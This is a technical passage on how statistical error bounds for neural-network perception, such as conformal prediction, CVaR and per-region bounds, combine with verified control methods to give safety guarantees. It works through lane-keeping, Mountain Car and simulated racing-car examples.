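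Other methods replace groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one that requires the failure rate to be correct on average when each image is weighted by a function h of its features. If h is 1 at night and 0 by day, this requires correct coverage at night. A smooth h can give images more weight as the light fades, which avoids a sharp boundary between groups.

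### Errors beyond the bound

A quantile limits how often large errors occur, but not how large they are. Suppose two networks have the same 99% quantile, and each has errors above 0.3 m on 1% of images. The first network's large errors are all 0.35 m, and the second's are all 2 m. If the lane-keeping car is in the middle of the lane, a 0.35 m error moves it by less than 0.2 m. A 2 m error moves it by 1.0 m, to the edge, and any disturbance in the same direction then pushes it past the edge.

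This difference may not matter for the probability of a safe run, because the proof no longer applies once the error exceeds the tolerance. It does matter for how severe an accident is and whether the car can recover from a single bad image.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level ε is the mean of the worst fraction ε of errors, so it accounts for the size of errors in the tail. For ε = 1%, it is 0.35 m for the first network and 2 m for the second.

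The team can bound CVaR without assumptions about the shape of the distribution if the error has a known maximum B. Suppose the software limits the reported offset to between −1.5 m and 1.5 m. While the car is in its lane, the true offset is between −1.0 m and 1.0 m, so B is 2.5 m. Let M be the largest of the N calibration errors. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of new errors above M is at most p = 1 − δ^(1/N). In the worst case all of those errors equal B, and the rest of the worst fraction ε equal M. Therefore, when p is at most ε,

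CVaR ≤ M + (p/ε)(B − M).

With 1,000 calibration errors and δ = 5%, p is 0.30%. If the largest error is 0.5 m, the mean of the worst 1% is at most 0.5 + 0.30 × 2.0 = 1.10 m. If the largest of 10,000 errors were also 0.5 m, the bound would fall to 0.56 m. Most of the bound for 1,000 errors therefore comes from allowing for errors larger than any the team has observed.

A less conservative bound follows because, for any threshold t, CVaR is at most t plus 1/ε times the average excess over t, where errors below t have zero excess. If the team fixes t in advance, the excess is a bounded score, and the betting bound from the previous section gives an upper limit on its average.

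Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, extends conformal prediction to average losses. It applies to any bounded loss that shrinks as the bound η widens, such as the excess of the error over η. The team sums the calibration losses, adds one loss of the maximum size to stand for the new image, and divides by N + 1. It then picks the smallest η that brings this figure down to the target. For N = 1,000 and a maximum loss of 2.5 m, the extra loss alone contributes 2.5 mm, so the team cannot guarantee a smaller average excess than that. Like the basic conformal bound, this one holds on average over calibration sets.

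### Why the mean of an unbounded error has no upper bound

All of these methods need the maximum B, and Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage showed in 1956 why none can do without it. Suppose a rule uses N errors to compute an upper bound on the true mean, and the bound is supposed to hold with confidence 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Suppose also that the rule usually returns a bound below 1 m for some network. If we alter that network so that one image in 100,000, chosen at random, produces an error of 1,000 km, a sample of 1,000 images contains no such error 99% of the time. The rule therefore usually returns the same bound, although the true mean is now more than 10 m.

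Making the error rarer and larger makes it less likely to appear in the sample, while the mean can be kept as high as one likes. A rule that is valid for every distribution must therefore return infinity with probability at least 1 − δ, as the previous section noted. The same holds for CVaR, because the mean of the worst errors is at least as large as the mean of all errors.

A quantile does not have this problem. Altering one image in 100,000 changes the rate at which errors exceed η by at most 0.001 percentage points, however large the new errors are. Conformal prediction and tolerance limits therefore do not need a maximum error.

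Resampling the calibration errors does not reveal the missing part of the tail either. Dean and colleagues note that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed data, generally fails to estimate the maximum of independent values correctly, even with unlimited data.

They also remarked in 2019 that measures such as CVaR require billions of samples to guarantee "five 9s of reliability", or 99.999%. They gave no calculation, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar figure. Applying it to the average excess over t, with ε = 0.001% and 95% confidence, gives a CVaR bound below the maximum B only when N exceeds about 15 billion.

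That number depends on the inequality as well as on the problem. The betting bound, which Bates and colleagues recommended in 2021, can be tighter when large errors are rare. If no calibration error exceeds t, about 300,000 samples give a bound below B, and 3 million give a bound about a tenth of the way from t to B. This is the most favourable case, because each error above t raises the bound. The samples must also be independent, which can mean 3 million separate drives.

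## Using verified control to turn an error bound into a safety guarantee

A statistical bound on the perception error, such as 0.35 m for the lane-keeping car, supports a safety guarantee only if the controller can tolerate errors of that size. A short theorem connects the bound to the controller's tolerance.

### The joining theorem

Suppose that two statements are true:

- **Control.** A run is safe whenever it starts in a given set of states, the disturbances stay within their limits, and the perception error is at most η at every step.
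- **Statistics.** In a new run, the perception error is at most η at every step with probability at least 1 − ε.

Then a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

To prove this, let A be the event that the error stays within η throughout the run, and let B be the event that the run is safe. The control statement implies that B happens whenever A does, so P(B) ≥ P(A) ≥ 1 − ε.

The control statement covers every sequence of errors within η, so the errors do not have to be independent. They may depend on the state, persist from step to step or always push the car the wrong way. If η is a tolerance limit with confidence 1 − δ, the conclusion has the same confidence. If η comes from conformal prediction, the probability 1 − ε also averages over the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

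The statistical statement covers whole runs, so a bound for one random image is not enough. The bound must hold at every step, which the next section explains how to achieve, but only while the car is in a safe state. If a run becomes unsafe, all the errors that led to its first unsafe state occurred in safe states. If those errors were all within η, the control statement would imply that the first unsafe state was safe, which is a contradiction.

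### The tolerance of the lane-keeping car

Substituting the action u = −0.5(x + v) into the car's dynamics gives

x' = 0.5x − 0.5v + w.

If |x| ≤ c and |v| ≤ η, the magnitude of the next offset is at most 0.5c + 0.5η + 0.2. This is no larger than c exactly when c ≥ η + 0.4, so the set |x| ≤ η + 0.4 is invariant. It fits inside the lane, |x| ≤ 1.0, if η is at most 0.6. The error tolerance η* is therefore 0.6 m, and with errors up to that size, a car that starts anywhere in the lane stays in it.

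A better proof could not raise this figure for the same controller and starting set, because an error of −0.61 m and a disturbance of 0.2 m would take a car at the left edge to 1.005 m. A different controller can tolerate larger errors. With u = −y, the car corrects the whole reported offset at once, so x' = −v + w and η* rises to 0.8 m. But the car then visits different states, so the team would have to calibrate again.

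An error limit of 0.35 m keeps the car within 0.75 m of the middle for as long as the limit holds. Because η* comes from the control proof, the team knows it before testing and can also use the data more directly, by counting the runs that contain an error above 0.6 m. If there are none in 1,000 independent runs, the zero-failure rule gives ε ≤ 0.30% with 95% confidence. Computing an error bound for ε = 1% and checking that it is below 0.6 m would guarantee only 99% safety from the same runs.

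### Why most large errors cause no accident

From offset x, the car is certain to be safe at the next step if the error v satisfies |x − v| ≤ 1.6. In the middle of the lane, it can tolerate an error of up to 1.6 m in either direction. At the left edge, it can tolerate any error from −0.6 m to 2.6 m, because an error to the left only makes it steer back harder. The smallest tolerance anywhere in the lane is 0.6 m.

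This is why the −1.5 m error in the earlier example was harmless in the middle of the lane but caused an accident at the left edge.

The failure probability ε counts both cases, so it is an upper bound on the accident rate and can be far above it. Suppose all errors are at most 0.1 m, except that 1% of runs contain a single error above 0.6 m. With only the small errors, the car stays within 0.5 m of the middle, and from there it remains safe after one error of up to 1.1 m. If only one in 20 of the large errors exceeds 1.1 m, at most 0.05% of runs are unsafe, although the theorem gives a bound of 1%.

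### What the control proof assumes

The probability 1 − ε accounts only for perception errors. The control statement also depends on conditions that it treats as certain:

- The dynamics model is correct, or its errors are small enough to count as part of the disturbance w.
- The disturbances never exceed their limits.
- Every run begins in the starting set.
- The controller receives each measurement and acts on it at the assumed time.
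- The verification software is correct, and the controller's code computes the same actions as the formula in the proof.

If the team can bound the probability that one of these conditions fails, it can add that bound to ε. For example, if ε is 1% and gusts exceed the limit in 0.5% of runs, at most 1.5% of runs are unsafe.

A delay in perception can greatly lower η*. Suppose the network takes one time step to process an image, so the controller acts on the previous offset. A push of 1 m then changes the following offsets by 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, … m, as the car overshoots the middle and swings back. The magnitudes of these changes sum to 10/3 m, compared with 2 m without the delay. In a long run that starts in the middle, the worst offset approaches 10/3 × (0.2 + 0.5η), so η* falls from 0.6 m to 0.2 m. A network with errors of up to 0.35 m would satisfy the original proof, but the car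 could leave its lane.

### Robust linear synthesis

The worst offset of the lane-keeping car, η + 0.4, is the sum of 1 m per metre of perception error and 2 m per metre of disturbance. Any stable linear system with a linear controller has similar constants. Dean and colleagues (2019) express the state as the sum of its responses to all past disturbances and errors. Let G be the largest deviation that errors of at most one unit can cause, so G = 1 for the car.

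Their error bound, which grows by at most S per unit of distance from the training data, creates a loop: larger errors take the machine further from the training states, where the errors may be larger still. Let R₀ be the largest error on the training data, and let d₀ be the furthest the machine would stray from the training states if perception were perfect. The error bound η and the distance d then limit each other:

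η ≤ R₀ + S·d and d ≤ d₀ + G·η.

Combining the two gives

η ≤ (R₀ + S·d₀) / (1 − S·G), provided S·G < 1.

The published formula omits the factor S in front of d₀, although the proof produces it. The distance d must also stay within the radius around the training states where the rate S is valid.

Suppose the lane-keeping network was trained only on images from the middle of the lane, where its error is at most 0.05 m, and that disturbances alone can move the car 0.4 m. If S is 0.5, the error is at most 0.5 m and the offset at most 0.9 m. If S is 0.6, the bounds rise to about 0.73 m and 1.13 m, so the proof fails. If S is 1, there is no bound, because a network with that slope could report an offset of zero everywhere and the car would never steer back. Dean and colleagues prove that the condition S·G < 1 is necessary for a class of systems, in the sense that if it fails, some error function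 with slope S makes the system unstable.

The method designs the controller as well as checking it. Linear equations describe all the responses that a linear controller can achieve, so convex optimization can efficiently search them for one that satisfies the condition. The search has to balance low sensitivity to perception errors against close path tracking, because no controller can be arbitrarily good at both.

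Dean and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an object that moves in two dimensions. One set of tests used images of a blurry white circle and a linear map for perception. Another used dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA, with perception handled by a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and by a program that matched each view to about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs, standard controllers drove the system away from the training data until perception failed, whereas the robust controllers kept it close to that data.

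The guarantee is worst-case, with no failure probability, and it depends on S. With four state variables and a radius of ten grid spacings, estimating S requires about 10,000 images per training state and an assumption about how smooth the error is between them. The theorem also treats the image as a function of the state alone. The paper allows for extensions to noise with a bounded effect on the network's output, but a change in weather may have a much larger effect.

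### Barrier functions with a margin for measurement error

Barrier functions can handle nonlinear dynamics. A barrier function b(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For many machines its rate of change has the form p(x) + q(x)·u, where p is the effect of the machine's own motion and q·u is the effect of the action. The controller may use only actions that satisfy

p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −α(b(x)),

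where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine can therefore approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and cannot cross.

This rule needs the true state x, but the controller has only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for an estimate that may be wrong by up to η:

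p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − η(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(b(x̂)).

The constants L_p, L_α and L_q limit how fast p(x), α(b(x)) and q(x) change with the state. Replacing x̂ with the true state can lower p + q·u + α(b) by at most the margin, so any action that passes the stricter test also satisfies the original rule. The margin grows with ‖u‖, the size of the action, because a stronger action can do more harm when its effect is uncertain. At each moment the controller solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise take.

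For the left edge of the lane, let b = 1 − x, let the car's sideways speed be u, and let α(b) = b. Without disturbances, the rule becomes u ≤ 1 − x̂ − η. With η = 0.3 and an estimated offset of 0.5 m, the car may drift left at no more than 0.2 m/s, compared with 0.5 m/s if the estimate were exact. At an estimated offset of 0.8 m, it must move right at 0.1 m/s or faster, because it may already be over the edge.

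The error tolerance in this method depends on the state. A permitted action always exists if η is below the larger of two values at every safe state:

‖q(x)‖ / (2L_q) and (p(x) + α(b(x))) / (2(L_p + L_α)).

The first is large where the controller has a strong and predictable effect on b, and the second is large where the machine stays safe without help. Dean and colleagues propose collecting more training images where the tolerance is small. In their error model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training states, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

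The tests used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When the pitch measurement had a constant error of 0.2, the Segway left the safe set under a standard barrier controller but stayed inside under the robust one. The same happened when each controller ran once with a model trained on 800 images to estimate position and pitch. The robust controller assumed errors of up to 0.2, and it kept the Segway safe in that run even though the largest error was 0.201.

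The theorem needs an error bound that covers the whole safe set, and the paper gives no distribution-free way to compute one. The team estimated the constants L from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. The paper describes a relaxed controller that always returns an action, but it may violate the safety condition to do so.

### Adding a conformal bound

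*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) combines the barrier condition with a probabilistic error bound. The method places a grid over the states and draws many noisy sensor readings at each grid point. It computes a conformal bound at each point, takes the largest, and adds an allowance for the distance between points. This sum bounds the error in every state with probability at least 1 − ε.

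This is stronger than average coverage. The impossibility results for individual images do not apply because the method also assumes that a simulator or similar source can supply repeated readings of the same state, and that the sensor and network outputs change smoothly between grid points.

The car also moves between measurements, while the controller holds its last action. The method therefore uses a margin Δ larger than the error bound and takes the next measurement before the car can move by the difference between the two. A larger Δ allows less frequent measurements but leaves fewer permitted actions.

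Yang and colleagues simulated a small racing car with 64 LiDAR rays in a hallway. With 400,000 training samples, 12,500 calibration samples and ε = 0.25, they obtained an error bound of 0.34 and set Δ to 0.35. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe 93% of the time, compared with 16% for a barrier controller without the margin.

The theorem guarantees safety with probability 0.75 over one interval between measurements and 0.75^m over m intervals. The car's top speed is about 1.4 and the spare margin is 0.01, so an interval lasts about 7 milliseconds and a run contains more than 4,000 of them. The guaranteed probability for a whole run is therefore practically zero, so the theorem does not explain why 93% of runs were safe. Most runs were safe because most errors above the bound did no harm.

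Guaranteeing a 93% chance of safety over a whole run would require lowering ε to about 1.7 in 100,000 per interval, and a finite conformal bound at that level needs more than 58,000 readings at each grid point. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the noise is independent from one interval to the next, but a reflective wall can distort many scans in a row. Counting the unsafe runs in the published results gives a better guarantee. If the 100 runs were independent, the seven unsafe ones give an exact binomial upper bound of about 13% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the simulated hallway and noise.

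### Reachability with an error set

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs together instead of checking one action at a time. A program begins with the set of starting states. At each step, it combines every state in the current set with every permitted error and disturbance to compute a set that contains all possible next states. If none of the T sets contains an unsafe state, every run that satisfies the assumptions is safe.

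Suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 0.1 m of the middle and η is 0.3. If the car can be up to r metres from the middle at one step, it can be up to 0.5r + 0.35 metres away at the next. Its maximum distance from the middle is therefore 0.40, 0.55 and 0.625 m after one, two and three steps, and approaches 0.7 m. Short runs can tolerate larger errors than long ones. A three-step run that starts exactly in the middle is safe with errors of up to 0.74 m, compared with 0.6 m for a run of any length.

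The computed sets can be much too large if the program doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. A crude program might treat the car's offset and its steering as unrelated, although the steering always opposes the reported offset. It would compute a limit of 1.5r + 0.35, which gives 0.5 m after one step and 1.1 m after two, so the proof would fail for a safe car. Better programs track the dependence, but for nonlinear systems they usually have to approximate it, and the excess can build up over many steps.

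The permitted error can vary with the state, which suits the regional conformal bounds of Geng and colleagues. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also uses sets whose centre and radius depend on the state. The paper studies an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown area, and a racing drone that flies through a series of gates. The aircraft model has six state variables and the drone model has twelve.

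The error sets must cover every state the aircraft can reach, but those states depend on the errors. To avoid this circularity, Li and colleagues begin with a very rough overestimate of the reachable states and learn error sets that cover all of it. If the computed runs then stay inside the overestimate, the aircraft cannot leave the covered region unless a perception error first falls outside the error sets, by the same argument used for the first unsafe state.

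When the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and tries again until it finds either a range in which the system is safe or a counterexample. It found lighting conditions in which the proof succeeds and others, such as a low sun, that can make the system unsafe.

The statistical part is weaker. The algorithm calculates the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, then fits the centres and radii so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside the sets. Because the same samples determine the sets, the inequality does not apply without a fresh calibration sample. Even with one, the resulting figure would be the share of individual outputs inside their sets, whereas the joining theorem requires the probability that no output falls outside its set during a run.

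### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a set of permitted network outputs for each true state. If every output stays within its set, the system is safe. When the lane-keeping car is at offset x, the network may report any offset from 2x − 1.6 to 2x + 1.6. In the middle of the lane, this range is −1.6 m to 1.6 m. At the left edge it is 0.4 m to 3.6 m, so the network can be very inaccurate but must still place the car left of center.

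Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, build contracts by working backwards from the safety requirement. They divide the states into cells and fit a linear formula for the network's typical output in each cell. The formula captures any consistent bias. An optimization program then finds the distance from this typical output to the nearest output that would violate the requirement, and the contract permits every output closer than that. Because the program only approximates this distance, the method subtracts the program's error margin from it.

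They also used the verification tool CBMC to check the controller's C code together with the contract. This can catch differences between the code and the mathematics. For example, the steering formula divides by the vehicle's speed, so the code has to use a different function to avoid dividing by zero.

One of the two case studies was a simulated electric vehicle that finds its lane with the network LaneNet. The images covered three types of road and two lighting conditions, and the finest partition had 160 cells. In parts of the state space, more than 90% of the network's outputs satisfied the contract, but near the middle of the lane the contract permitted almost no outputs.

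The cause was Hsieh and colleagues' safety requirement that the tracking error, which combines the offset and the heading, never grow from one step to the next. If the lane-keeping car is 1 cm left of the middle, a perception error of just over 1 cm in the wrong direction makes its offset grow, even without a disturbance. The proof therefore does not cover states near the middle of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap less important because a car there is safe, but a car that keeps its lane well spends much of its time in those states. Requiring only that the car stay in its lane would avoid the problem in this example.

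The lower bound for each cell comes from at least 300 images and Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1, which subtracts 6.2 percentage points from the observed share of images that satisfied the contract. If no image in a cell violated the contract, the zero-failure rule would subtract only 0.76 points. The 90% confidence applies to each cell separately, so on average up to 16 of the 160 bounds could be wrong.

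Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these shares as the probability that the system is safe. They drew states and environments uniformly in a simulator, and a real car encounters them in different proportions. Each share is also a fraction of individual images, as in the landing study.

### Correcting perception while the car drives

While the car is moving, its controller has only the network's output, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract to get the set of states that could have produced that output. They prove that acting on the riskiest of these candidates keeps the system safe under three conditions: the true state is always among the candidates, the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one.

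They learned the reversed contract with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give a range of plausible states. The data were 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving. The correction had little effect on progress and lengthened successful trips by 2.8% on average.

All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, which supports the second condition. The first condition, that the true state is among the candidates, held for only 91.2% of the test data. A conformal bound could provide a probability that the first condition holds by measuring, on fresh runs, how much the candidate sets must grow to contain every true state.

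The third condition depends on the shape of the safe set. It is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle in front, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It can fail in a lane with two edges if risk means distance from the middle. Suppose the lane-keeping car's candidate positions range from 0.7 m right of the middle to 0.9 m left of it. The controller acts on the riskier left-hand position and moves the car 0.45 m to the right. If the car was actually 0.7 m right of the middle, it ends up 1.15 m from the middle, outside its lane, even though the true state was among the candidates.

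## Covering a whole run instead of a single image

The joining theorem needs an error bound that holds at every step of a run, and a bound for single images is much weaker. Suppose the lane-keeping network errs by more than 0.6 m on 0.1% of images, and each run has 500 images. The share of runs with at least one such error can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

If each run has 500 images, and low sun blinds the camera throughout one run in 1,000 but the network otherwise works, 0.1% of images fail and so do 0.1% of runs. If instead a flash of reflected light spoils a single image in half of the runs, 0.1% of images still fail, but 50% of runs contain a failure. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) calls the guarantee for one moment sample-wise and the guarantee for a whole run trajectory-wise.

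Multiplying the probabilities for each step is correct only if errors at different steps are independent. Since 0.999 to the power of 500 is 0.606, this calculation gives 39.4% as the share of runs with a failure. That figure is far too high with the low sun, which makes it overly cautious, but too low with the flashes, so a team that promised at most 39.4% would be making a false claim.

### Dividing ε among the steps

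The union bound does not require errors at different time steps to be independent. It works like the Bonferroni correction, with time steps in place of candidate networks. If the error at each step t exceeds a bound η_t with probability at most ε/T, the probability that any of the T errors exceeds its bound is at most T × ε/T = ε.

The team computes a separate conformal bound for each step, using the errors at that step in N calibration runs. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the same step-by-step division to forecasts, treating each whole series as one exchangeable sample.

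This method requires many runs. For ε = 5% and T = 500, the allowed failure probability at each step is 0.01%, and a conformal bound at that level is infinite with fewer than 9,999 runs. With exactly 9,999, the bound at each step is the largest error in any run at that step, and the team must label about five million images.

The result is also looser than necessary. The sum of the probabilities equals the true failure rate only if no run contains two failures, as in the flashes example. Perception errors usually cluster, because whatever spoils one image tends to spoil the next. The fraction of runs that fail is therefore below ε, and smaller bounds would have been enough.

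### Scoring each run by its largest error

A team can instead reduce each run to one number, its largest error:

R = max(|v₁|, …, |v_T|).

Every error in a run is at most η exactly when R is at most η, so a conformal bound on R covers the whole run. The runs must be exchangeable, but as Pang and Margellos (2025) point out in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, the errors within a run may be correlated in any way.

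For ε = 5%, this needs only 19 runs, whatever their length, and the bound is the largest of all 9,500 errors. But the 5% is an average over calibration sets, and with so few runs the true failure rate varies widely between sets. For one set in 20, it is above 14.6%. Using the largest error as a tolerance limit, so that the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, takes 59 runs, which is still far fewer than 9,999.

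The drawback is that a large error at one step raises the bound for every step. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 0.5 m of the middle of the lane and its perception error is at most 0.1 m, except in the shadow of a bridge, where it can reach 0.7 m. Every run spends two steps in the shadow. The largest-error bound is then about 0.7 m, above the 0.6 m tolerance, so the proof fails.

Yet the car is safe. Errors of up to 0.1 m keep it within 0.5 m of the middle. Under the bridge, two steps with errors of up to 0.7 m can take it to 0.8 m and then 0.95 m from the middle, but its maximum offset shrinks again afterward. Proving this requires a bound that is loose under the bridge and tight elsewhere.

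### Letting the bound vary with time

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply the error at each step by a weight a_t before taking the largest:

R = max(a₁|v₁|, …, a_T|v_T|).

If C is the conformal bound on this score, then with probability at least 1 − ε the error is at most C/a_t at every step t, where a_t is the weight for that step. A smaller weight therefore gives a looser bound. Suppose the two steps under the bridge have weight 1/7, all others have weight 1, and C = 0.1 m. The error bound is then 0.7 m under the bridge and 0.1 m elsewhere, and the proof succeeds.

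An optimization program chooses the weights by minimizing the (1 − ε)-quantile of R over one set of runs. The weights must sum to 1, since otherwise the program could shrink them all to zero. The team then has to compute C from a second set of runs, because weights fitted to the first set make that set's scores smaller than those of a new run.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the method with the union bound at ε = 5%, which sets a coverage target of 95%. They forecast the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps and the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter over 25 steps, and repeated each test with 100 random splits of the data. On average, the weighted bounds covered 95.6% of whole runs for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the F16. The union bound covered 99.5% and 99.3%, so its bounds were wider than the target required. The improvement was greater for the pedestrians, probably because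 the forecast errors had longer tails and the union bound uses a more extreme quantile.

The choice of objective affects which steps get tight bounds. Because the weights sum to 1, minimizing C maximizes the sum of 1/η_t. Halving a bound of 0.02 m therefore counts 50 times as much as halving a bound of 1 m, although the larger bound is more likely to make a safety proof fail. Pang and Margellos minimize the average bound instead. They subtract an offset r_t from the error at each step, take the largest difference as the score, and add the offsets back to get the bounds. On four datasets, their regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of Cleaveland and colleagues. In one case the optimization took 0.12 seconds, whereas the older program took more than 9,000.

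*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the weighted score to a learned dynamics model, whose errors also accumulate along a run. Weisman and colleagues calibrate the uncertainty that a Kalman filter computes as it combines a motion model with successive measurements, so their bounds vary with that uncertainty. The bounds can be tight in easy conditions, but a safety proof made before the run would also have to limit how large the computed uncertainty can become.

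Time-based bounds suit forecasts, which become less accurate further ahead, but a camera's errors depend more on where the car is. If traffic varies so that the car can reach the bridge anywhere between steps 280 and 320, a time-based bound has to be about 0.7 m for nearly all of those steps. When the proof allows for errors that large over 40 steps, the maximum offset approaches 1.1 m and the proof fails again, even though no run spends more than two steps in the shadow.

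### Letting the bound vary with the state

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, attach the bounds to places instead of times. Geng and colleagues extended the method later that year. It starts from complete runs, recorded with the controller that will be used, and has five steps:

1. Divide the possible states into M box-shaped regions, using one part of the calibration runs.
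2. In each of the remaining runs, find the largest perception error that occurred while the machine was in each region.
3. Give each region j a share ε_j of the failure probability, so that the shares add up to ε.
4. For each region, compute a conformal bound η_j from its largest errors, at failure probability ε_j.
5. Compute the reachable sets, allowing errors of up to η_j wherever the state lies in region j.

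A run that never enters a region cannot violate the bound there, so its error for that region can count as zero. Leaving such runs out is also valid but usually gives a larger bound.

The guarantee follows from a union bound over regions. In a new run, the probability of an error above η_j inside region j is at most ε_j, so the probability of such an error in at least one region is at most the sum of the ε_j, which is ε. The joining theorem then implies that the whole run stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 1 − ε.

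The sum now covers a handful of regions instead of hundreds of time steps, so each bound needs fewer runs to be finite. If ε = 5% is split equally among seven regions, each region's bound needs 139 runs, whereas splitting it among 90 time steps would require 1,799 runs for each bound. Adding regions still means that each bound uses a more extreme rank. With 1,500 runs that visit every region, a single region would use the 75th-largest error as its bound, while each of seven regions would use its tenth-largest. Splitting a region therefore helps only if it separates large errors from small ones well enough to make up for the more extreme rank.

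The boundaries matter as much as the number of regions. A genetic algorithm searches for them, starting from 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half, combines pairs of survivors and moves some boundaries at random. A division scores well if its bounds are small in the regions that the machine visits often and early in the run. Early steps count more because an early error has more time to widen the later reachable sets. In the Mountain Car test, the weight falls by 10% with each step, so each step after about step 44 has less than 1% of the first step's weight.

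Waite and colleagues tested how much this search contributes. With seven regions of equal width, the largest reachable set in Mountain Car was 0.203 wide. Optimized boundaries reduced it to 0.145 without the extra weight on early steps and to 0.115 with it.

They gave every region the same share, ε/M. Geng and colleagues also let the algorithm choose the shares. A region with a few very large errors benefits from a bigger share because its bound can then leave out more of them, while a region where all errors are similar loses little from a smaller one.

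### When a reachable set lies in several regions

When the reachability program's set of states straddles a boundary between regions, the program splits the set into branches and applies each region's error bound to the branch inside that region. In the bridge example, one branch might contain the cars already in the shadow and another the cars still approaching it. Keeping the branches separate preserves the information that no car stays in the shadow for more than two steps.

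Branches can split again at every step, so their number may grow exponentially. The simplest remedy is to delete any branch that lies entirely inside another, since the larger one already covers all its states. Waite and colleagues report that, for seven regions in Mountain Car, this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the largest reachable set. Enlarging some branches so that they contained others cut the time further, to 3,096 seconds, but raised the maximum width from 0.115 to 0.154.

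Geng and colleagues add a limit on the number of branches. When the branches exceed it, the program groups those whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set. It represents each branch by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. To merge a group, it averages the polynomials and widens the interval until the new set encloses every branch in the group.

Merging keeps the guarantee, because a set that encloses all the branches contains every state in any of them. It can only enlarge the sets, which can make a true safety claim harder to prove.

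### The Mountain Car test

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to roll back up the hill on its left to gain enough speed to climb the hill on its right. A network estimates the car's position from an image, but the controller receives the true velocity, so the statistical bound covers only errors in position.

The researchers used 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps each: 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They had trained the network on images without blur but blurred the images in all of these runs, which made the errors large in some places and small in others. The experiment shows that calibration can account for conditions missing from the training data. It does not test a change in conditions after calibration, because the calibration and test runs had the same blur.

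The table gives results from Geng and colleagues for regions with equal shares and for the time-weighted bounds of Cleaveland and colleagues. The total width is the sum of the reachable sets' widths over all steps. Coverage is the share of test runs in which every perception error stayed within its bound.

| Error bounds | Total width | Largest width | Computing time (hours) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
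| Two regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| Three regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| Four regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-weighted, weights from 150 runs | 6.219 | 0.240 | 48.9 | 95.2% |
| Time-weighted, weights from 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the total width was 21% smaller than for the best time-based bounds, but the computation took more than five times as long. Four regions gave a slightly smaller total width than the time-based bounds, but two or three did not. Choosing the shares as well as the boundaries made little difference. With seven regions, it gave a total width of 4.362 instead of 4.360.

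The comparison has some weaknesses. The time-based method that Pang and Margellos had published a month earlier might have been a stronger competitor. The best settings were also chosen from several for their results. Of the four time-based settings, the one with the smallest total width also had the lowest coverage, as one would expect if some of its advantage came from a calibration set with unusually few large errors.

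More seriously, the runs started at positions anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the reachable sets in their table only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. Geng and colleagues describe 200 intervals of width 0.0001, which add up to the same fifth. The 5% failure probability is an average over the whole range. If all the failures came from starts in the middle fifth, 25% of the runs that start there could have an error outside the bounds. Sets computed for the whole range would avoid this problem. Waite and colleagues plotted such sets for their best method and the time-based one, and those for their best method were smaller at every step.

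### The racing-car test

The racing car example adds a second dimension to the regions and a wall to avoid. The car takes a corner in a simulated hallway at constant throttle, using 21 LiDAR readings. A network and a particle filter estimate how far the car is from its planned path and how much its heading differs from the path's direction. The particle filter tracks many guesses of the car's position and keeps those that fit the readings. The controller uses the estimates to steer 15 degrees left or right.

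Geng and colleagues again recorded 4,000 runs, this time of 50 steps, or five seconds. They used 1,000 to divide the floor plan into regions, 1,000 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

The regional bounds had a much smaller advantage here. With nine regions and optimized shares, their reachable sets covered 2.456 m², 0.5% less than the 2.469 m² for the best time-based bounds. Computing times were similar, at 212.5 and 195.5 hours respectively. The sets stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.82 cm for the time-based bounds. Either result proves that the car misses the walls in any run whose errors stay within the bounds.

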